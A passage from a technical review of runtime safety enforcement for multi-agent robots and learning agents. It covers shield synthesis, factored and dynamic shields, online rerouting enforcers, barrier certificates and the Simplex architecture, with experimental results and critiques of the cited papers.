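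| Correction of (go, go) | Boolean cost | Counting cost | Cost if holding A costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (go, wait) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (wait, go) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (wait, wait) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The boolean cost does not distinguish between the corrections at all, and the counting cost only rules out holding both robots.

The tool looks for the shield with the lowest worst-case total cost over a deviation period, which lasts until the shield and the agents agree again. The worst case is finite only under an assumption about how long the agents can keep making unsafe choices. Earlier work on shields treated violations as isolated faults in a correct design. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead assume a bug in how the agents interact, since developers often build each agent for its own task and neglect the global rules. They therefore let the designer set a bound b on the number of consecutive unsafe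 outputs. A larger b makes the shield more robust but enlarges the game.

A minimum-cost shield may always correct the same agent, as the traffic-light shield does when it settles every tie in favour of the highway. Bharadwaj and colleagues call a shield fair if, when it has infinitely many chances to repair an unsafe output either by changing agent p's action or by changing only other agents' actions, it leaves p's action alone on infinitely many of them. At the crossing, a fair shield cannot hold B for ever while letting A through. But the definition doesn't limit how long B may be held. A shield that holds B a million times for every time it holds A is still fair, so a designer who wants B to get a regular turn needs a stricter rule.

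The experiments test the method in two settings. In the first, two agents move on a grid with one charging station. They must not collide, and neither may enter the station on the step after the other has left. The second is a simulated warehouse with two rows of shelves, where three drones choose among 17 precomputed flight paths. The drones must keep their distance from one another and must not run out of power away from the charger. Only one at a time may enter a row or use the charging station or the drop-off point. The cost function penalized the shield for correcting one of the three drones.

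| Case | Bound b | Reachable game states | Time to find all safe corrections | Time to find the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, two agents | 2 | 887 | 245 s | 67 s |
| Grid, two agents | 5 | 3,456 | 245 s | 830 s |
| Warehouse, three drones | 2 | 41,544 | 3,545 s | 3,019 s |
| Warehouse, three drones | 5 | about 750,000 | 3,545 s | 9,822 s |

The larger warehouse problem took about 3 hours 43 minutes on a laptop processor, most of it spent choosing between corrections already known to be safe. Engineers run this computation once, before deployment, but must rerun it whenever the rules, the map or the number of drones changes.

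### Shields for agents that learn together

In multiagent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time by trying actions and receiving rewards. The usual way to discourage collisions is to give a negative reward for each one. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) tested how well this works by raising the penalty step by step. With independent Q-learning, a simple algorithm, collisions still occurred, and on two of the four maps the agents eventually learned not to travel to their targets. CQ-learning, in which agents take account of one another only where conflicts arise, did better but still did not reliably avoid collisions.

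ElSayed-Aly and colleagues then added a single centralized shield that checks the joint action of all the agents. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it penalizes the agents it corrected. They tested this with two agents on each of the four maps, where each agent had to reach a target without hitting the other. They also tested a factored shield, which divides the work among several smaller shields. The results below all used CQ-learning and are averages over ten runs after 1,000 training episodes.

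| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, centralized shield | Reward, factored shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

There were no collisions with either kind of shield. The centralized shield also raised the reward on three of the four maps, possibly because removing unsafe actions made learning more stable. The large gain on the MIT map is weaker evidence than it looks, because independent Q-learning without a shield had no collisions there and earned a reward of 77.33, more than CQ-learning earned with either shield.

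ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not synthesize a centralized shield for more than two agents on these maps, so they used factored shielding. Each small shield covers one region, here a block of 3 by 3 cells, and checks only the agents inside it. To cross a border, an agent requests to leave one shield and join the next.

In a corridor of six cells, for example, one shield might cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. A blue agent is staying in cell 3, and an orange agent in cell 4 wants to move there. The second shield would allow the move, but the first blocks it because the agents would collide. Both shields must allow the move, so the orange agent stays in cell 4. This is safe only if the second shield has not let a third agent into cell 4 in the meantime. The synthesis tool ensures this by assuming that the neighbouring shield might block any request to leave.

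One test of the factored shield had four agents move between positions in an open space, using a learning algorithm based on neural networks. During 20,000 training episodes without a shield, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and about 14,419 times in another, where each crossed to the opposite side. With the factored shield they never collided. Rewards in the first task were similar with and without the shield, but in the second the unshielded agents earned more. The tool synthesized every shield in these experiments within two minutes.

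### Growth with the number of agents

The main objection to computing a shield in advance is that a centralized shield has to consider all the agents together, so it has the same state explosion as design-time verification. At the crossing with heavy robots, n robots sharing the cell give 2 × 3ⁿ safe states, with up to 2ⁿ joint actions in each. Ten robots give 118,098 states and at most 1,024 joint actions in each, which a computer can handle. Twenty give about 7 billion states and up to about a million joint actions in each. Leaving out the agents' programs makes the model smaller, but the number of states still triples with each added robot.

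A coarser model helps if the specification does not need the omitted details. In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' corridor example, the model for a centralized shield records only the distance between the two agents, not their positions. Bharadwaj and colleagues shielded three drones in the warehouse, one more agent than ElSayed-Aly and colleagues shielded on their maps, using a model with only a limited set of places and flight paths. So the number of agents alone does not determine whether a single shield can be computed, but neither group went beyond three agents with one.

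For some problems, even a coarse model is too large. Könighofer reports that shielding the original Pac-Man game was not feasible because of its huge state space. The same talk lists four remedies: guaranteeing safety for only a limited number of steps, computing the shield separately for each state, treating the ghosts as independent, and ignoring distant ghosts. The result was a probabilistic shield, which uses a learned model of each ghost's behavior and bounds the probability of being caught. This shield is useful, but it lacks the absolute guarantee that makes the safety game attractive.

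Factoring keeps the absolute guarantee, and the size of each game depends on the most agents a region must accommodate, not on the total number of agents. A warehouse with 100 regions and at most two robots in each needs 100 small games instead of one very large one, and regions with the same layout can share a solution. This works if the agents affect one another only at close range, as in collisions. A rule such as "no more than five robots may draw power at once" applies to the whole warehouse, so no regional shield could check it without information from the other regions.

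A regional shield built for two robots also has to keep a third one outside, and waiting at borders is one reason the factored shield sometimes led to worse policies than the centralized one. The method needs a default action that is always available and safe. Staying put served that purpose in the experiments, but a heavy robot that is already rolling cannot stop immediately. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew the regions by hand, using their knowledge of each problem, and left automatic factoring to future work. Their largest experiment had four agents, so the claim that factored shields scale to large teams rests mostly on the argument about region size.

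Other methods split the problem differently. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gives each agent its own local shield and proves that together these shields protect the whole system. It also warns that such local shields often do not exist. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the model into parts that can be solved in parallel. Adalat and colleagues also describe dynamic shielding, in which shields merge, split and recompute themselves as the agents move closer together or further apart. This avoids preparing for combinations of agents that never occur, but it requires some synthesis while the agents are moving.

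## The case for computing corrections while the agents run

A shield computed in advance contains an answer for every joint state the model allows, but the agents will never reach most of those states. Even in a team of fifty, each robot has a limited number of near misses in a day, usually with one or two others. People who favour computing corrections during the run therefore conclude that an enforcer should solve only the conflicts that arise.

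They also object to a centralized shield because it has to know the state of every agent and be able to override any of them at once, which is hard to arrange for a large team. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) instead puts an enforcer on board each agent. When nearby agents discover that their plans conflict, their enforcers compute new paths on the spot.

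### Who knows what

The agents move on a map of cells, one cell per time step. Two agents can communicate if they are at most d cells apart, or if a chain of other agents, each within d cells of the next, connects them. All agents connected this way form a communication group. In one example with d = 2, the green and red agents are four cells apart, but the blue agent is two cells from both, so all three belong to one group. A purple and a black agent elsewhere on the map form a second group.

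Agents in a group share their positions and their plans for the next ℓ steps, where ℓ is the lookahead. They know nothing about agents outside the group.

Raju and colleagues point out that guaranteeing safety without global information is undecidable in general, so they restrict themselves to local safety properties. A safety property is local if the whole system satisfies it whenever every communication group does. "No two robots in the same cell" is local, because two robots about to enter the same cell are close enough to communicate. The limit on how many robots may draw power at once is not local, and no regional shield could check it.

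### Rerouting a robot

In the main example, a blue robot at (4,2) plans to go three cells left, and a green robot at (2,4) plans to go three cells down. Both would be in cell (2,2) at time 2. Blue has the lower priority, so its enforcer has to find another path.

The component that does this, the pathfinder, builds a graph with a node for every combination of cell and time. An edge leads from a cell at one time to a neighbouring cell at the next. The pathfinder deletes the edges out of every node where a robot with higher priority will be. Green will be in (2,2) at time 2, so the node for that cell and time becomes a dead end. The pathfinder then searches for a route from blue's present position to its destination, (1,2), allowing it to arrive up to k steps after the earliest possible time. With k = 3, blue may arrive from time 3 to time 6.

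The search returns "ltlld", which stands for left, up, left, left, down:

| Time | Green | Blue, original plan | Blue, new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2,4) | (4,2) | (4,2) |
| 1 | (2,3) | (3,2) | (3,2) |
| 2 | (2,2) | (2,2) | (3,3) |
| 3 | (2,1), arrived | (1,2), arrived | (2,3) |
| 4 | | | (1,3) |
| 5 | | | (1,2), arrived |

Blue arrives two steps late. (One passage in the paper misprints the path as "ttlld", which would leave blue at (2,3).) There is no quicker detour because the robots in this example have to move at every step. If blue could wait one step before setting off, green would be out of the way in time and blue would be only one step late.

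When several robots conflict, they replan in order, starting with the lowest priority. For example, if the blue, green and red robots would all reach the same cell at time 2, blue reroutes and sends its new path to the other two. Then green reroutes, and red continues as planned because its path is now clear.

The collision rule in these examples forbids two robots from being in the same cell at the same time, but it lets two neighbours swap cells in a single step, which would be a head-on collision on a real floor. In a more realistic simulation with eight robots and buildings, Raju and colleagues required robots to stay at least two cells apart, which rules out such swaps.

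When there is no detour, the enforcer looks for any single step that is safe. If there is none, it uses the occupancy graph, which contains every occupied cell except those of the highest-priority robot and records which robot is in each. The enforcer finds the shortest route to an empty cell, and every robot along that route moves one cell forward, as in a sliding puzzle. Raju and colleagues demonstrated this with nine robots packed into a 3 by 3 square, where the one in the middle could not get out until others moved.

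This last resort weakens the decentralization. Raju and colleagues say each enforcer can modify only its own agent's behaviour, but here one enforcer determines the next move of several agents. The approach works only if the others carry out the moves they receive.

### Taking turns to give way

If priorities never changed, blue would have to give way at every meeting and might never arrive. A system is in livelock when its agents keep moving but some make no progress. For this reason, Hierarchical Cooperative A*, an earlier path-planning method with fixed priorities, cannot guarantee that every agent arrives in finite time.

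Raju and colleagues prevent livelock with flags. For each pair of robots that has communicated, each robot keeps a flag about the other, initially 0, and sets it to 1 on reaching its own destination. If only one robot's flag is 1, that robot has the lower priority. When the second robot arrives, both flags return to 0. If the flags are equal, an order agreed at the start decides priority.

In the example, the initial order puts blue below green, so blue has to give way. Green arrives at time 3 and sets its flag, so green then has to give way to blue. When blue arrives at time 5, both flags return to 0 and blue has to give way again.

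Raju and colleagues state that this always produces a complete ranking of the agents, but their definitions allow a circular ranking. Suppose the initial order is green lowest, then red, then blue. Blue meets green and then reaches its destination, which puts blue below green. Red, which has met neither of them, now joins the group. By the initial order, green is below red and red is below blue. Each robot is then below another, so none has the highest priority, although the proofs about progress assume that one does. Ranking the robots by when they last reached a destination would avoid the circle, but their clocks would have to agree.

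### What the theorems promise

The theorems assume that the safety property is local, that every agent can wait in its cell, and that the map is 2-edge-connected, meaning that every cell can still be reached from every other if any single connection between cells is removed. The crossing in the earlier sections doesn't meet this last condition, because a robot parked in the west can leave only through the shared cell. A warehouse with dead-end aisles doesn't meet it either.

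Under these assumptions, Raju and colleagues claim four properties:

- **Correctness.** The new paths are safe and end where the agents intended to go.
- **Minimal deviation.** An agent's path stays the same if it is not involved in a conflict. This is weaker than minimal interference, because it says nothing about how large a correction may be once there is a conflict.
- **Boundedness.** Every agent reaches its destination within a fixed number of steps.
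- **Completeness.** If a centralized shield that recovers within ℓ steps could keep the system safe, the enforcers can too.

The bound is much looser than the paper's introduction suggests. Raju and colleagues write there that the maximum deviation is linear in the number of agents, but their Lemma 3 gives n²ℓ steps for n agents. An agent that starts with the lowest priority may have to wait for the other n − 1 agents to take their turns, each of which may last up to nℓ steps, and may then need another nℓ steps to reach its own destination. The total is (n − 1)nℓ + nℓ = n²ℓ.

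For 50 agents with a lookahead of 10, this comes to 25,000 steps, or about seven hours at one step per second. A bound linear in n, nℓ, would be 500 steps. The bound also applies only to plans of at most ℓ steps. Raju and colleagues divide longer journeys into blocks of ℓ steps and treat the end of each block as a new destination, so an agent could in theory lose 25,000 steps for every ten it planned. Typical delays are probably far shorter, but they tabulate only computing times, not how late their agents were. Their theorem therefore guarantees that no agent waits for ever, but not that agents progress at a useful rate.

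Correctness also depends on robots being able to stop or turn at any step. With heavy robots like those in the previous section, a short lookahead might reveal a collision too late.

### How long a correction takes

Raju and colleagues ran their enforcers, written in Python, on a computer with a 2.2 GHz Core i7 processor. They recorded the total computing time for each detected collision:

| Agents | Grid | ℓ | k | Best case | Worst case | Nodes in the game for a centralized shield |
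|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 × 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.092 s | 0.276 s | 10¹³ |
| 5 | 5 × 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 s | 1 s | 10²² |
| 20 | 50 × 50 | 10 | 5 | 1.29 s | 25.8 s | 10¹⁸⁸ |
| 50 | 50 × 50 | 10 | 5 | 1.67 s | 83.5 s | not given |

Centralized synthesis was intractable for more than four agents on a 5 by 5 grid, while the online method handled 50 agents on a grid with 100 times as many cells. Map size did not affect its running time, which for three agents was 0.092 seconds on both a 5 by 5 and a 50 by 50 grid.

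The best case is a collision that one agent can resolve alone. In the worst case, all the agents are in one group and replan one after another. In every row, the worst time is exactly the best time multiplied by the number of agents. Raju and colleagues prove that the time grows at most quadratically with the number of agents, and the measured times grew more slowly than that. Going from 20 agents to 60 raised the worst case from 25.8 to 102 seconds, about a fourfold increase, whereas quadratic growth would give a ninefold one.

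They define the pathfinder's graph as having a node for every cell and time step, which would give about 40,000 nodes. However, they report only 750 nodes for 50 agents, or 15 per agent. Even 40,000 is negligible compared with 10¹⁸⁸, so the advantage over centralized synthesis remains.

Whether these times are short enough depends on what the agents are. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) that an enforcer cannot halt the environment while it computes a correction. In 1.67 seconds, a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres and a car at 50 km/h covers 23 metres. In 83.5 seconds, the robot covers 125 metres and the car more than a kilometre.

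The group also discovers a conflict at most ℓ steps before it happens. If cells are one metre wide and robots move at 1.5 metres per second, ten steps take 6.7 seconds. In the best case the computation finishes well within that time, but in the worst case it finishes more than a minute after the collision. To avoid this, the robots would have to be able to stop safely while they compute, and stopping would delay the robots behind them.

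Faster code would help, and a group of 50 robots that all conflict with one another must be rare. But Raju and colleagues' times include no radio traffic, because they simulated communication with shared memory. If 50 robots in turn each needed half a second to announce a new path, about as long as one check took on Phillips and colleagues' drones, the announcements alone would take 25 seconds.

### Computing between decisions

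Many agents do not have to make a decision at every moment. A robot driving along a corridor, for example, has no choice to make until it reaches the end. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) use the time between decisions to compute a shield for the next decision only.

They consider one controlled agent among others whose behaviour is uncertain but follows known probabilities. While the agent is in the corridor, the shield considers the others' possible moves and computes, for each option at the next junction, the lowest achievable probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. It allows an option if that probability, multiplied by a threshold δ between 0 and 1, is no higher than the probability for the safest option. Suppose three options have risks of 2%, 3% and 20%, and δ is 0.5. Half of 3% is 1.5%, which is below 2%,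 so the shield allows the second option. Half of 20% is 10%, so it blocks the third. The shield always allows the safest option, even if it is dangerous, so the agent always has a permitted action.

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Looking ahead up to 17 steps, the shield took at most a second in each of 200 measurements. Computing a shield in advance for a comparable problem, with a horizon of only 10 steps, had taken about six hours. A simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield and 54 without it.

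These results depend on the agent being able to wait, which moving vehicles often cannot do. The method does not guarantee a maximum computing time, so the agent may reach the junction before the shield has finished. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps considered, and at 20 steps the slowest computation took about three seconds.

Checking one prepared plan instead of searching for a new one also saves time. In model predictive shielding, the agent has a backup plan, such as braking to a halt, and the enforcer allows the agent's next action only if the backup would still work afterward. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions a multiagent version in which only some of the agents need to switch to their backups.

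Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply online synthesis to dynamic shields, which merge when agents come close and split when they separate. Each agent starts with its own shield, which solves a safety game covering only the states reachable in the next k steps. A merged shield considers the joint actions of all the agents it covers. A shield recomputes when its k steps run out or its agent is about to leave the area it covers. The method also avoids the waiting at borders that made factored shields inefficient.

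In simulations with 4, 8 and 12 agents that had momentum and could brake, the dynamic shields prevented all collisions. With 12 agents, the same learning algorithm with penalties instead of a shield averaged 38 collisions in one task and 44 in another. Xiao and colleagues also tested control barrier functions, which prevented all collisions too. With 12 agents, average rewards were somewhat lower with control barrier functions than with dynamic shields, at −138 against −129 in the first task and 18 against 21 in the second, but these differences are no larger than the reported spread of the results.

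Those tests gave the shields a correct model of how the agents move. When the agents had to learn the model themselves, the safety rate stayed above 90% with up to eight agents, well short of a guarantee. Xiao and colleagues did not analyse how computing time grows. If all the agents gather in one place, the shields merge into a single centralized one, so the method, like Raju and colleagues' enforcers, is slowest when the agents are most crowded.

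### Barrier certificates for moving robots

Control barrier functions require no search. They suit robots whose positions and speeds vary continuously, and they reduce enforcement to a small calculation that each robot repeats many times a second. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) applied this method to teams of robots that choose their own accelerations in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*.

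For two robots i and j, they define a function that compares how fast the robots may approach each other with how fast they are doing so:

h = √(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(distance − Dₛ)) − closing speed

Here Dₛ is the smallest permitted distance between the robots, and αᵢ and αⱼ are their maximum accelerations, which also limit their braking. The square root is the highest closing speed from which maximum braking by both robots could still stop their approach without them coming closer than Dₛ. The pair is safe while h is zero or more.

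The enforcer then keeps h from falling too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −γh³

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When h is large, the right-hand side is very negative and the robots may do almost anything. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero too, so h can never become negative. Zhou and colleagues' certificates for vehicle platoons rest on the same idea. They use it to check a finished controller, whereas Wang and colleagues use it to correct whatever the controller requests.

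Suppose two robots drive straight at each other at 1.5 metres per second each, so their closing speed is 3. Each can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², Dₛ is 1 metre and γ is 1. Working out the condition at three distances gives:

| Distance | Highest safe closing speed | h | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 m/s | 3 | Nothing, as even full acceleration is allowed |
| 5 m | 4 m/s | 1 | Closing speed must fall by at least 0.5 m/s², so each robot brakes at 0.25 m/s² or more |
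| 3.25 m | 3 m/s | 0 | Closing speed must fall by 2 m/s², so both robots brake as hard as they can |

Hard braking from 3.25 metres would use up exactly the 2.25 metres available. In practice, the robots would have begun to slow down earlier.

Each robot applies these conditions by solving a small optimization problem at every instant. It looks for the acceleration uᵢ closest to the one its own controller requested, ûᵢ:

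minimize ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖², subject to one condition for each nearby robot and to the limit αᵢ

Each condition is linear in the acceleration, so each neighbour rules out the accelerations on one side of a straight line. The remaining accelerations form a polygon, and the robot takes the point in it nearest to its request. At 5 metres, the filter makes a robot that requests constant speed brake at 0.25 m/s², but leaves a request to brake at 0.4 m/s² unchanged. The filter therefore changes the request as little as the conditions allow at each instant.

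Two robots divide the correction in proportion to how hard each can brake, so a robot that can brake three times as hard as the other makes three quarters of the correction. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, had already compared three ways of dividing the correction, one of which works without knowing the other robot's limits.

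The number of conditions does not grow with the team, because Wang and colleagues prove that robots beyond a certain distance satisfy them whatever they do. On a laptop, the computing time per robot barely changed with the size of the team:

| Version | 20 robots | 60 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot computes its own correction | 6.00 ms | 5.99 ms | 8.05 ms |
| One computer corrects all the robots | 11.8 ms | 28.8 ms | 238.3 ms |

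A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers about 1.2 centimetres in 8 milliseconds, so the calculation fits easily between commands. With decentralized control, however, robots slow down earlier. In a simulation where 20 robots swapped places across a circle, they moved much more slowly near one another than they did with central coordination.

The guarantee requires every robot to start in a safe state and do its share, and the polygon to contain at least one acceleration. A robot surrounded by others may have none left. For this case, Wang and colleagues designed a stricter version in which every robot keeps enough room to brake to a standstill, and brakes if the optimization has no solution. In a simulated encounter between two robots, this version intervened for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the standard one. A relaxed version, which stays safe as long as a solution exists but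 does not guarantee that one exists, intervened for 2.9 seconds.

Safety in this method does not ensure progress. Two robots that meet head-on may deadlock, with both stopping and staying there. Wang and colleagues detect this and nudge both robots in the same rotational direction, so that they pass each other as if following a traffic rule. The nudge does not help a robot with no permitted acceleration left, and livelock remains possible because the filter has no information about where the robots are trying to go. Raju and colleagues' enforcers have that information, so they can bound the delay, though only loosely.

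Eight small wheeled robots running under barrier certificates swapped positions in a confined space without colliding, although their own controllers ignored collisions. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that lets outside researchers run their own control programs remotely on its robots. The laboratory applies barrier certificates, updated more than 30 times a second, to every program, so it can accept programs that nobody there has verified.

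### Larger teams and older information

As robots crowd together, each has more conditions to satisfy, and the conditions are more likely to conflict. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, reduce the number of conditions by making only one robot in each pair responsible for avoiding the other. Each robot calculates how far it would have to depart from its intended acceleration and announces this as a bid, and the lower bidder takes responsibility. If neither can satisfy the condition alone, both enforce it. In simulations with 3, 8 and 20 robots in a 6-by-6-metre square, the robots stayed a safe distance apart. Autenrieb and Spiller report no computing times, so their evidence for better scaling is mainly the smaller number of conditions.

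For very large teams, Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026), in *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, represent the swarm as a probability distribution over space, constrain the distribution as a whole, and derive rules for individual agents from those constraints. Constraints on density alone do not ensure that any two particular robots stay apart, which is why Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, plan routes for the whole swarm but keep a barrier filter on every drone.

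Mikołajczyk and colleagues simulated teams of 25 to 100 drones and found that outdated information can limit a team's size even when the calculation is fast. The drones share one radio channel and transmit in turn. If each turn takes 5 milliseconds, a drone hears from each of the others every 125 milliseconds in a team of 25, and every 500 milliseconds in a team of 100. The researchers varied the length of the turns to separate the effect of this delay from that of crowding. No team had collisions without the delay, but with it, collisions began once the interval between updates exceeded 175 milliseconds for 25 drones and 125 milliseconds for 100. In a more realistic test, where a measurement error persisted until the next update, the limit for 100 drones fell to between 75 and 100 milliseconds.

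A simple formula explains why. The filter keeps drones 0.70 metres apart by its own estimate, and they collide at 0.30 metres, so the estimate can be wrong by 0.40 metres. The tolerable age of the information is therefore

0.40 m ÷ closing speed

At 0.8 metres per second the formula allows a delay of half a second, which is just enough for 100 drones. At 4 metres per second it allows only a tenth of a second, and these drones can fly at up to 8 metres per second. The formula is only a rule of thumb, because nobody knows in advance how fast two nearby drones will approach each other. The simulated drones could also change velocity instantly. Real drones need time to brake, so they would probably tolerate less delay.

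Widening the safety margin made collisions more frequent when the drones had to pass through a bottleneck. Predicting each neighbour's current position from its last few messages worked better. Predictions that assumed constant velocity extended the tolerable interval by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, and those from a small neural network extended it by a factor of about 2.3, though the two methods did about equally well when measurement errors persisted between updates. Mikołajczyk and colleagues recommend predicting only when the interval exceeds the limit, because at shorter intervals the prediction errors themselves cause collisions.

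## The case for verifying the enforcer instead of the agents

The Robotarium can run visitors' programs unverified only because its operators trust its barrier filter. Advocates of the fourth position want that trust to rest on proof, so they verify the enforcer before deployment and use it to guard components that are too complex or change too often to verify.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point to an advantage of run time assurance that shields share: engineers can change the main controller, or make it more complex, without repeating the proof. The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, which did not depend on any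 proof about the pilot, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind began as a way to upgrade control and radar systems safely while they were running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, illustrate the need with a factory line manager who refused a tested improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not help. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them, and if they upgrade the majority, faulty output from a bug in the new version wins the vote.

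Simplex instead pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simple, verified one, the fallback, and puts a verified switch between them. Suppose robot A is driving towards the shared cell at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s², so it needs 1.125 metres to stop. The fallback only brakes. Twice a second, while the cell is occupied, the switch does the following:

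1. It measures A's distance from the cell.
2. It works out the worst that the unverified controller could do before the next check, which is to drive on at full speed for 0.75 metres.
3. If A could still stop after that, it passes on the unverified controller's command. Otherwise it hands control to the fallback.

The switch therefore acts when A is less than 1.125 + 0.75 = 1.875 metres from the cell. If A is 1.9 metres away, the switch can wait, because A will still be at least 1.15 metres away at the next check. If A is 1.8 metres away, the switch has to act now, because A might be only 1.05 metres away by the next check.

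In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) call a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely from that state. Their switching rule uses a barrier function h, which measures how far the system is from an unrecoverable state. If λ is the most that h can fall in one step, the switch gives control to the fallback when h < λ. It ends the fallback's control only when h > mλ, with m greater than 1, so that control does not flip back and forth at every step.

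Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. Audience members rewrote the controller while it ran and could insert any bug they liked. Their changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

### What engineers must prove

Four claims together establish safety:

| Claim | At the crossing |
|---|---|
| From any recoverable state, the fallback keeps the system in recoverable states | Braking from 1.5 m/s takes at most 1.125 metres, and a stopped robot stays where it is |
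| The switch acts while the state is still recoverable, whatever the unverified controller does | A covers at most 0.75 metres between checks |
| The switch and the fallback run on time, and no other program can alter them | An endless loop in A's route planner cannot delay the brakes |
| The system starts in a recoverable state | A starts at rest outside the cell |

Engineers need not prove that the unverified controller is correct or that it ever produces an output. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback does not have to do the same job as that controller and only has to maintain or recover safety. If the unverified controller keeps triggering the switch to the fallback, the system stays safe but does no useful work. For example, a delivery robot that keeps braking delivers no parcels. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present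 the method as a way to increase confidence in safety, and still expect engineers to have some confidence in the unverified controller.

### Deadlines

Much of *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niz, Andersson and Moreno, concerns the third claim in the table. They argue that exhaustive verification does not scale to real systems and cannot cover machine-learning components whose behaviour nobody can determine at design time. Enforcers can be exhaustively verified because they are small and fully specified at design time.

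Their example is a drone that must stay inside a rectangular fence. They call a state enforceable if some command keeps the drone within the enforceable states, so these states correspond to a shield's winning region. At the end of each period, the enforcer passes on the command if it is in a set of approved safe commands and otherwise substitutes any command from that set. It steps in when the drone's distance from the fence is no more than its braking distance plus the distance it can fly in one period, the same sum as at the crossing.

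All this assumes that a command arrives by the end of the period. Several tasks usually share a processor, and a task that runs longer than planned can make its own output and that of other tasks late. A common scheduling scheme gives priority to tasks that repeat more often. Under this scheme, every task meets its deadline if the tasks' ratios of longest running time to period add up to at most 0.69.

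Suppose three tasks with periods of 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds need at most 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds. Their shares of processor time add up to 0.6, so the schedule works if the stated times are right, but for unverified code they may be wrong. The operating system therefore gives each task a budget and pauses it when the budget runs out, which protects the other tasks. The paused task still has no output, so de Niz and colleagues reserve extra time, E, beyond the task's stated time, C. If the task has not finished after C, a second verified component, the temporal enforcer, uses E to issue a safe default command, such as hovering. With reserves of 1, 2 and 4 milliseconds, the total rises to 0.66, which still passes the test.

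The approach was tested on a small drone that a person flew with a game controller. The component that checked the commands used a general-purpose logic solver whose maximum running time was never established. When the solver took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence. An enforcer can therefore fail even when its rule is correct, if nobody has bounded how long the check takes.

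### When one correction causes another violation

Enforcers that work on their own can fail when combined. In *Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Andersson, de Niz and Moreno (2019) flew two drones with one enforcer that kept them inside a fence and another that kept them a minimum distance apart. When one drone approached the other, the separation enforcer pushed the second drone away until it reached the fence. There, the fence enforcer required it to stop while the separation enforcer required it to keep moving.

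The method looks for a command that all the enforcers approve. If there is none, it drops the enforcer with the lowest priority and tries again. When the fence had priority, the drone stopped and the other drone came too close. When separation had priority, the drone flew out of the fenced area. The priorities that engineers set at design time therefore determine which requirement fails.

The separate proofs could not have ruled this out. Each shows that some command is safe for its own requirement, but not that a single command is safe for both. To guarantee both, engineers would have to compute the enforceable states for the combined requirement. These would exclude some positions near the fence when another drone is close, so the enforcer would have to act sooner, perhaps by restraining the approaching drone. But the computation would have to cover both drones together, and it would grow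 with the size of the team, much as it does for a centralized shield.

Mehmood and colleagues' distributed version of Simplex gives each agent its own fallback and switch, which avoids a joint computation for the whole team. The fallbacks satisfy the same kind of barrier condition as Wang and colleagues' robots. Each agent in a pair is responsible for half of the condition, so neighbours don't need to negotiate.

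They proved that the whole team stays safe if every agent uses the architecture and starts in a recoverable state. One agent from another company without the architecture would break the first condition. The analysis also assumes that all agents make their checks simultaneously and, in the flocking example, that each agent senses its neighbours' positions and speeds accurately. As with Wang and colleagues' filters, the fallback must also have at least one permitted acceleration available.

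In a simulated flock of 15 robots, an ordinary flocking rule repeatedly let robots come too close to each other before the flock settled at about 40 seconds. With the architecture, no robots came too close, the flock settled at about 18 seconds, and the robots spent on average only 2.47% of the time under their fallbacks. These results compare two runs from one starting position, so they are weak evidence of how often the fallbacks would intervene in general.

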